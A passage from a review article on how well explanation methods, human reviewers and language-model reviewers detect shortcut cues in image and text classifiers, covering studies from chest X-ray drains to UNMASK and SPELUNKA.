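A deep network that relies on a tag may also use the bones differently, but an unusual heatmap of the bones doesn't show that the network relies on a tag. Some methods can detect that a cue is missing from an image if the reference images contain it, as expected gradients did in the Seattle audit.

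Other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the researchers fitted a concept vector to each. Scores for these six concepts did not differ detectably between faulty and sound networks. The scores revealed the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested them as separate concepts, and did not reveal the blur even then.

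Influential training examples revealed the cue if the researchers started from a test image that contained it. In the 2020 experiment with birds and dogs, 91% of the most influential training images for such test images had the planted backgrounds. Someone who starts from an image without the cue has no reason to expect this pattern. A common check on this kind of explanation is the share of influential images that belong to the same class as the test image. This measure improved for faulty networks, which could give false reassurance.

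Adebayo and colleagues also tested a program that looks for concepts by itself. It cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. The program isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### The chance of meeting a rare cue

The engineer might inspect more images and hope that one contains the cue. If a share p of the images contain it and she picks n at random, each pick misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance of meeting it at least once is

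1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a cue appears on 1% of images, the chance that 50 random picks include at least one image with the cue is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 300 picks, the chance is about 95%.

| Share of images with the cue | 10 images | 50 images | 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| **5%** | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| **1%** | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| **0.1%** | 1% | 5% | 26% |

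If each image has a probability p of revealing the shortcut, a person needs to view about 3/p images to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Frankfurt doctors who noticed the children's shoulders needed only a few images, because every X-ray in two of their three classes showed a child.

A person can see an image with the cue and not realise that something is wrong. If the cue is on 1% of images and a person has a one in five chance of realising this each time they see it, they would notice it on only 0.2% of images, and the chance of a discovery in 300 images would fall from 95% to 45%. Many people would also need to see the cue twice before they suspected a pattern. The chance of seeing it at least twice is 9% with 50 images and 80% with 300.

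How the images are chosen matters as much as their number. For example, if a collection has 20 classes of equal size and a fifth of one class carries a watermark, only 1% of all the images have it. Ten random images will include a watermarked one 10% of the time, while ten from the right class will include one 89% of the time. This is a good argument for going through a model class by class, and for methods such as SpRAy that process every heatmap. Explanatory guided learning, which summarises the whole model as a list of rules, also avoids relying on a random sample.

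### Heatmaps that implicate a cue the model ignores

An engineer who does notice the tag may wrongly conclude that the network relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues gave sound networks images with a planted cue and compared the resulting heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a faulty network, one that relies on the cue. On hand X-rays with the tag, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for sound networks and 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty ones. On dog photographs the gap almost disappeared, and with plain gradients the sound networks scored slightly higher than the faulty ones (0.76 versus 0.71).

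A tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, and some heatmap methods may respond to edges whether or not the network uses them. If a network ignores the tag, an intervention test, such as the one used to compute the spurious score, would show that. Concept vectors raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps in these experiments.

### Two hundred people, with and without a warning

For the study with people, Adebayo and colleagues returned to dog breeds and the five-point scale, now asking whether participants would recommend the model for use. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers randomly chose who would receive an explicit warning about possible cues. Participants saw the model's answers alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives the median ratings:

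| Shown with the answers | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Heatmaps (SmoothGrad)** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Concept scores** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. All three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. With influential images, however, the sound model also got a 3, so those participants did not tell the two models apart. Heatmaps and concept scores seem to have made people somewhat doubtful about the faulty model without convincing them that it was unfit for use.

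The warning helped only the people who saw concept scores. These scores can include the suspected cue by name, so someone who knows what to look for can read it off, whereas someone looking at a heatmap has to work out what a bright region means. People who were warned but saw only the models' answers rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

These ratings are a rough measure of whether participants discovered the shortcut. A participant could give a 2 for the wrong reason, or notice the cue and still think the model good enough. Most people know what a dog looks like, which makes a misplaced heatmap easier to recognise than on a knee X-ray. But the participants saw only a limited set of pictures, and an engineer with a week and access to the data could find more.

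### Can a classifier tell faulty models from sound ones?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people manage to use. They replaced the person with a second network that receives an explanation and classifies the model behind it as faulty or not.

The researchers used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes and planted one of three cues: a small square, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They trained the second network on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

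The idea comes from information theory. If the second network is as good as it can be, its average error, measured in bits, is

error ≈ 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If faulty and sound models produce the same range of explanations, D is 0 and the error is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the two ranges never overlap, D is 1 and the error is 0. In practice the second networks were seldom good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

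The table gives the range of scores across the three cues. The "hardest images" lacked the cue and belonged to a class that had nothing to do with it:

| Explanation | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, hardest images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heatmaps** | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| **Influential training images** | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
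| **Concepts** | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

On the 3D shapes, the second network identified faulty models almost perfectly from heatmaps of images without the cue. So a faulty model's explanations can differ from a sound model's even when the cue is absent, unlike in the three-input example. Planting a cue in one class apparently changes how a network processes the other classes.

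This is not the same as a person finding the cue. The second network was trained on explanations from 140 models, labelled to show which were faulty, and all the faulty ones used the same cue as the models in the test. Someone who could prepare such a training set would already know the cue. The network also only classifies a model as "faulty" or "sound", without identifying what is wrong. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in the heatmaps of the hardest images that a human could obviously use, and write that the information is often imperceptible to people. It would be more useful to know whether a network trained on squares and stripes could detect reliance on a new cue, such as a blur.

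Their criticism of the earlier measures is well founded. They built an artificial explanation method whose heatmaps were pure noise and scored it with the measures from the 2022 study. It reached 0.97 for a known cue, compared with 1.00 for a perfect method. Their own score separated the two, giving the noise method 0.51 and the perfect method 0.82. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities near zero for pairs of random images, so the similarity index seems to depend heavily on how the images are prepared. Its values are safer for comparing methods within one experiment than for judging how convincing a heatmap would look to a person.

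### Students who flagged suspicious concepts

More recent studies have asked people to correct models as well as judge them. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) worked with networks that score an image for a set of concepts and then predict the label from those scores alone. People can check such a network by reading its concepts, without needing an image that contains the cue.

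Six computer science graduate students each took part in one session. They reviewed two kinds of network, trained to tell either waterbirds from landbirds or cats from dogs. One kind had roughly 100 to 200 concepts, each a group of similar image patches. The other kind had 10 to 30 concepts with written names, such as "harbor" or "hooked seabird beak".

The shortcuts were only partly unknown to the students, who had been warned in the sense used in the 2022 study. In the instructions, the researchers explained what a shortcut is, gave the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow, and asked the students to flag misleading concepts. They also said that they had added some potentially spurious concepts to the named list. They did not say which ones, but a person who expects shortcuts can easily flag "harbor" in a list for recognising birds.

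Even so, the two students who reviewed each trained network did not always agree. Their average agreement on the patches was 98% for birds and 82% for cats and dogs, but on the named concepts it was only 51% and 45%.

The researchers then corrected the networks in three ways. They deleted the flagged concepts, deleted them and trained further, or applied their own method, CBDebug. This method measures how strongly each flagged concept appears in every training image, then shuffles the labels to create a version of the data in which the concepts no longer predict the label. A small classifier estimates the probability η that a given combination of label and concepts comes from the shuffled version, and the image gets the weight

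u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on grass is rare in the real data and more common after shuffling. If η is 0.8, the image counts four times as much as usual. A waterbird on a beach with an η of 0.2 counts a quarter as much. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the flagged concepts into images with low weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

| Correction | Patches, birds | Patches, cats and dogs | Named concepts, birds | Named concepts, cats and dogs |
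|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| **Flagged concepts deleted** | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| **Deleted, then further training** | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| **CBDebug** | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

The gains with CBDebug are indirect evidence that the students flagged useful concepts, although the result for birds with named concepts varied by 16 points between sessions. Deleting concepts seriously harmed the networks with short concept lists, which had few others to rely on.

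Further training on the same data also introduced new shortcuts. In the published example, the original bird network used "beach", "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds and "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After the deletion and ordinary retraining, "water" and "bamboo" were among its five most important concepts. Someone who flagged concepts only once would have missed these two.

### Physicians correcting heatmaps of the ear

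*MEDebiaser* is a program that lets physicians redraw a model's heatmaps. Shi, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested it with six ear, nose and throat physicians, each paired with a machine-learning engineer. The model labelled conditions in 3,084 endoscope images of the ear, and an image could have several labels.

The physicians looked at Grad-CAM heatmaps, outlined the areas the model should have used, and retrained it. The program could first show the images most likely to need correction, such as those with uncertain predictions. All six physicians finished the task in three to five rounds. Each outlined 18 to 49 labels, which took 6 to 19 minutes.

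The study had no hidden shortcut. The physicians' instructions were to look for biased images, "particularly those with infrequently occurring labels and label co-occurrence", and the program showed how often each label occurred and which labels occurred together. The participants therefore knew what kinds of problem to expect. On a seven-point scale, physicians gave the program an average of 5.7 for reducing the problem with rare labels, while engineers gave it 4.8. Two engineers remarked that the performance figures had hardly changed.

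Shi and colleagues measured the effect of corrections separately, on chest X-rays. Physicians outlined the relevant areas in 100 images chosen for a rare finding, pleural thickening. Retraining with a penalty for heatmaps that did not match the outlines raised the AUC for this finding from 0.613 to 0.675, while retraining on the same images without the penalty left it unchanged. Precision remained low, at 16%, so most of the model's positive findings were still wrong.

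One physician said that explanations for correct predictions usually made sense, and that he corrected the wrong predictions first. Two physicians accepted the heatmaps for correct predictions and redrew only those for wrong ones. A shortcut typically produces a right answer for a wrong reason, so this habit would leave it in place. The habit could even strengthen the shortcut, because the program saves an accepted heatmap as an outline and uses it in the next round of training. In a blinded version of the study, researchers could add a mark to some of the images and count how many physicians accept a heatmap that highlights it.

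### Camera and compression traces

The blurred background was the hardest of the planted cues to detect. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary image collections contain cues that are even harder to see. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels that people rarely notice but a network can pick up. These traces depend on settings such as the aperture or the strength of JPEG compression.

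Such a trace can become a shortcut if it correlates with the content of the picture. The researchers examined about 40 million captioned images from LAION that still had their camera metadata, and sorted the captions automatically into 6,238 topics. Football pictures were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, because sports photographers stand far from the action. Exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

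The researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how strongly JPEG settings were associated with labels in ImageNet. It was only 0.047 for the standard collection and 0.067 for the larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

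A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed the training images so that a chosen share had their class's setting and the rest had a random one, then trained a network on each version. They had each network classify test images by finding the most similar training images. In one run, only training images of the right class shared the test image's compression, and in the other, only those of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the runs shows how much the network relies on compression instead of image content.

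This distraction grew with the strength of the link between JPEG setting and class. With a strong link, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link. A random test split would therefore have made the most affected networks look best. When the researchers removed the link, the network became worse at recognising JPEG settings than one trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that even the weak link naturally present in ImageNet has an effect.

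They obtained similar results for camera settings. They drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION, in which the association between settings and topics was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The camera interfered most with networks trained on the set with the strongest association, and these networks were also the worst at recognising content.

Like other cues that cover the whole image, these traces would hardly show on a heatmap. A table of camera settings against labels can reveal them, but only if someone kept the settings.

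Correcting such a shortcut may be easier than finding it. Training with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey made networks much less sensitive to both compression and camera traces. Corrections aimed at one kind of trace also reduced sensitivity to others, whereas on UrbanCars suppressing one shortcut had strengthened another. The difference may be because the traces overlap in the fine detail of the pixels, so blurring weakens many of them at once, while the UrbanCars shortcuts, a car's background and the object beside it, have nothing in common.

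## Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, and language models as reviewers

A model's mistakes can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in its correct answers. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed the errors of a DenseNet-121 network trained on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection to recognise collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), among other tasks. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest. A radiologist noticed that many of the X-rays in which the network had missed a collapsed lung showed no drain.

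Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then checked every test X-ray labelled as a collapsed lung for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The network's overall AUC of 0.87 hid a difference between cases with a drain (0.94) and cases without one (0.77). The cases without a drain matter most, because a collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

The published precision figures are even further apart, at 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, but precision also depends on how many cases there are to find. If the same false alarms count against both groups, a network that found the same share of cases in each group would still score 0.90 and 0.69, because cases with a drain are four times as common.

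The gap in AUC does not prove that the network used the drain, because doctors may be more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence because it changed the data. In the original data, drains were not equally common in men and women, and classifiers performed significantly differently on the two sexes. After balancing the mix of drains, the study found no significant difference.

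Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that an audit like theirs depends on the auditor recognising a pattern, so they also tried an automatic search. It clustered the X-rays of collapsed lungs by the network's internal activations and looked for clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error one. On X-rays of bones, the same method failed to separate the subgroups they already knew about. As with SpRAy, a person still has to interpret the clusters, and researchers have since tried using language models for this step.

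### Sorting features with a language model

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on the chest drain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They did the work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Goodfire released it on 5 November, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

The training set had 1,152 X-rays from the CheXpert collection, each from a different patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither. The drain therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, as the source of the image did in the Seattle team's first dataset. The classifier was a single linear layer on top of RAD-DINO, an image network that summarises each X-ray as 768 numbers. The researchers trained only the linear layer.

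To find out what the summaries contained, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. It approximates the activations z for one patch of an X-ray as a sum:

z ≈ Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, and aⱼ is how strongly feature j responds to the patch. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, but only 64 could be active for any one patch. Each of RAD-DINO's 768 numbers may respond to several unrelated things, whereas the autoencoder's features can be more specific because there are 16 times as many and few are active together. The directions dⱼ are concept vectors that the autoencoder finds without anyone supplying example images of each concept, though someone still has to name them.

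*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar decomposition to the input image instead of the activations. The features then don't depend on the model, so researchers can use the same features to compare different models.

Fel and colleagues shortlisted the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. For each feature, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the five training X-rays on which the feature was most active, with the active patches highlighted. It described the highlighted structure and gave it a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the whole list through two prompts:

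| | Tube prompt | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Description of the problem** | Every collapsed lung in the training data comes with a chest drain | A spurious cue is not evidence of a collapsed lung but may go with the label |
| **Features kept** | 24, with a tube score of 8 or more | 38, with a spurious score of 8 or more |
| **Examples** | Drains crossing the lung at various angles | Drains, ECG leads, printed text, image borders |

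The two lists had 18 features in common.

People had already sorted features like these for text using a method called SHIFT, in which a person reads descriptions of a language model's features and removes those that should not matter. The test used short biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, the original classifier was 63% accurate on balanced data, and SHIFT with further training raised this to 93%.

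That article also reports a new run in which removing all 55 chosen features gave 88.5%, removing only the ten closest to individual words gave 85.6%, and removing only the other 45 gave 84%. A list of gendered words might therefore have worked nearly as well on this test. A chest drain is harder to specify in advance, because it can enter on either side and cross the lung at any angle.

### Turning the chosen features into a penalty

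The researchers next used 600 other X-rays, 150 for each combination of diagnosis and drain. They scored each X-ray by how strongly the chosen features responded to it. Among the X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, they paired the highest-scoring 40% with the lowest-scoring 40%. They did the same for patients without one, which made 240 pairs in all. The average difference within the pairs, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector v for whatever the chosen features detect. Both X-rays in a pair have the same diagnosis, so the vector should contain little of the disease itself.

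The researchers then retrained the linear layer with a penalty for using that direction. The simplest version is the Right Reason ClArC penalty that Pahde and colleagues used on skin images. For a linear layer with weights w, it equals (w · v)².

One direction may not be enough. Suppose three numbers summarize an X-ray, one each for disease, a drain on the left and a drain on the right. If drains are equally common on both sides, v is about (0, 0.71, 0.71). A classifier with weights (1, 1, −1) has no penalty, since w · v = 0, but its score rises by 1 for a drain on the left and falls by 1 for a drain on the right. Adding a second direction, (0, 0.71, −0.71), gives this classifier a penalty of 1.41² = 2. Fel and colleagues took extra directions from the main ways the pair differences varied, and eight directions worked better than one.

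Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data. With the directions from the language model's features, several versions of the penalty, including the one above and one based on gradient times input, matched or exceeded 56.0%.

The improvement over 33.3% is large, but with a worst-group accuracy of 56%, the classifier still gets nearly half of that group wrong. The test set had only 25 X-rays per group, so a single X-ray changes a group's accuracy by 4 points in any one run. A small lead over balanced training could therefore easily be chance.

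### How autonomous was the search?

Fel and colleagues call the procedure autonomous. This is true of the sorting, in which the language model judged all 120 features without receiving drain labels or feature statistics. The other steps relied on people's knowledge of the shortcut.

The general prompt never mentions drains, but it lists medical devices, image borders, printed text and patient positioning as kinds of spurious cue. It also describes the genuine signs of a collapsed lung. The ECG leads, text and borders that the language model picked out all belong to kinds on that list. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can recognise examples of the kinds of cue it has been told about. Finding a kind of cue missing from the list would be a harder test. The chest drain was also a well-known example of a shortcut by 2026, so the language model's training data probably included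 it.

The shortlist also depended on the drain, because every training X-ray with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other X-ray did. Ranking features by how well they separated the diagnoses therefore also ranked them by how well they detected drains. The ranking needs no drain labels, but this perfect correlation makes the drain unusually easy to find.

The 600 scored X-rays are a bigger problem, because balancing them required drain labels. Half of them broke the link between drain and diagnosis. A dataset with a perfect shortcut would contain no such X-rays, and a developer who had them could train on them. The balance also helps with the pairing. If 80% of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed drains, as in ChestX-ray14, even a perfect ranking would leave drains in half of the lowest-scoring 40% of those X-rays.

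Finally, the researchers used worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients to choose the penalty strength and the number of directions. Measuring that accuracy again required drain labels.

The results also don't show whether the classifier used the ECG leads, text or borders, because worst-group accuracy measured only its reliance on drains. The eight directions from the general prompt contained almost all of the drain direction that the researchers had fitted from labels (0.983, where 1 would be all of it). The figure for the tube prompt was 0.982. The improvement may therefore have come entirely from the drain. Tests such as erasing the printed text would show whether the other cues mattered.

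Training can also re-encode a penalised cue elsewhere in a model, so developers have to repeat the inspection after each correction.

### UNMASK and patterns in text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts without a named shortcut and includes an intervention test. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it mainly to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

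GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, read batches of examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns that might be shortcuts. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any sentence pair, such as whether the second sentence contains "not" or "never". The program removed duplicates and faulty code from the 625 proposals, which left 172. It then kept the patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and selected the top ten.

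The measure of association was the odds ratio. When the second sentence contained a negation word, 53% of the pairs were contradictions, so the odds of a contradiction were 0.53/0.47 = 1.13. Without a negation word, about 28% were contradictions, so the odds were 0.39. The odds ratio was therefore roughly 1.13/0.39 = 2.9.

To test whether a classifier used these patterns, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove the pattern and keep the relationship between the sentences. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the right label had stayed the same. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if the edits significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than 3 points on average. They tested two older text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. Half of the ten patterns were:

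| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall after editing | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than two words in common** | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| **Second sentence over 1.5 times as long** | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| **Negation word in second sentence** | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| **"And", "but" or "however" in first, "never" or "always" in second** | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 points | BERT only |
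| **"Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second** | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The edits confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Earlier research had described the main ones, word overlap and negation, so the results are good evidence that the method recovers known shortcuts.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the test had only 27 usable sentence pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava use the row as an example of a strong association that the classifiers don't exploit, but the average fall was well above the 3-point threshold, and a test with so few pairs could fail to detect that the classifiers use the pattern.

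A person checked 100 accepted edits, 50 from MNLI and 50 from a collection of online comments. The correct label was unchanged in 94, and the pattern was gone in 98. However, even a correct edit can change other things about a sentence, and the program often removed several patterns at once. The measured drop is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern.

On two collections of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the proposed patterns. These were words such as "excellent" and "stupid", which are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion, and Ravuru and Srivastava regard the result as correct. The edits probably confirmed none because each had to preserve the opinion, so GPT-4o could replace "excellent" with another word of praise without changing the classifier's answer. If so, the test shows that no single word was essential but doesn't establish whether the words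 are shortcuts.

In the task of detecting toxic online comments, UNMASK's patterns included words for religion, race and sexual orientation. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of the patterns to define balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. Groups based on simple word statistics reached 68.2% with the same correction. With a different correction, word statistics did better than UNMASK's patterns (69.3% against 66.0%).

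### SPELUNKA and searches for images

Shortcuts can also affect systems that have no right answers to compare with. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, studied vision-language models that rank photographs by how well they match a search term. One model captions every photograph and another extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. SPELUNKA then compares how often each term appears in the top-ranked photographs and in the whole collection:

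Δ = share among top-ranked photographs − share among all photographs

In one test, the researchers turned half of a set of television photographs grey and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, so Δ was 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, the largest difference for any term. When they removed the black-and-white direction from the model's representation of the search term, grey photographs appeared about as often in the results as in the whole set, which confirms that the model had used the cue.

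Captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile for 70% of smiling people and 10% of the others. If 40% of the people in the top results and 20% of all people are smiling, the captions will mention smiles in 34% and 22% of photographs. The observed difference is 12 points instead of 20, but it has the right sign. In general,

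observed Δ = (α − β) × true Δ

where α is the rate of correct mentions and β the rate of false ones. The proof assumes that both rates are the same for the top results as for the rest. This could fail if the captioning model shares the search model's associations, for example if it tends to describe well-dressed people as smiling.

When the researchers searched a collection of faces for "person", one model's top results over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points and smiling people by 12.3. They repeated the search on a second collection, and 14 of the 15 associations they compared went in the same direction, so most of these associations do not depend on a particular set of photographs.

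Parent and colleagues also used 16 of the terms found for each search to predict which photographs would rank in the top 5%. The AUC averaged 0.93 over six searches, compared with 0.79 for a method that clusters the images. This shows that the terms describe the ranking well, but legitimate terms could also describe it well.

Parent and colleagues' Waterbirds test is weak evidence. SPELUNKA extracted words such as "water" and "trees", but every photograph in that dataset has a water or land background, so a captioning model would produce those words whether or not the audited model relied on the background. Parent and colleagues say that SPELUNKA does not determine whether an association is harmful or relevant, and that it cannot replace human judgement in high-stakes uses.

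### Machine and human reviewers compared

None of these three studies had people and language models look for the same shortcuts, so any comparison has to combine results from different tasks.

Language models could review far more material than people, but Goodfire's experiment did not show this. A statistical filter removed 99% of the features, and the language model then judged 120. Neuhaus and colleagues' reviewer judged 10,000 ImageNet components in 13 hours. At that rate, 120 would take less than ten minutes. SPELUNKA makes better use of a machine's speed by captioning up to 2,000 photographs per search. A cue on 1% of them would appear about 20 times, whereas a person looking at 50 random photographs would have a 39% chance of seeing it. However, SPELUNKA discards terms that appear fewer than ten times, so it would miss a cue on 0.1% of the photographs. Cost is not much of an obstacle,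 since a full UNMASK run on MNLI cost $9.54 in language-model fees.

Evidence on the models' medical knowledge is mixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues had a medical vision-language model describe features of CT and MRI images. In a separate run, the same model picked the right description from five for 83 of 100 features from one image network and 70 of 100 from another, where guessing would give 20. These were the features that seemed easiest to interpret, and no medical expert has yet checked the descriptions. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such models can fail badly on particular findings in chest X-rays. A model that cannot recognise a finding may well mistake it for a spurious cue. In Frankfurt, by comparison, only the doctors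 questioned the highlighted shoulders.

Language models' judgements vary with the prompt. A tube is a medical device, so the general prompt should have selected all 24 features that the tube prompt selected, but it selected only 18 of them. Ravuru and Srivastava measured how well language models detect simple patterns in sentences, checking the answers against code. Qwen3-32B was right 93.9% of the time, and the weakest of three models was right 79.3% of the time. On patterns that combined two conditions, these figures fell to 84.8% and 58.2%. People are also inconsistent, and in Enouen and Galhotra's study, pairs of students agreed on only about half of the named concepts.

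Each automatic method also misses some kinds of pattern. UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic and writing style. On the online comments, its patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled, but not "male" or "female". SPELUNKA can find only what a caption mentions. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that methods that compare groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, miss failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal.

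People did poorly when Adebayo and colleagues planted a cue without warning them, and heatmaps did not clearly show the blurred background. SPELUNKA's grey photographs are the most comparable test of a machine reviewer. The reviewer found a cue that covered the whole image and that nobody had named in advance, but greyness is easy to see and describe. A caption would be much less likely to mention the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied.
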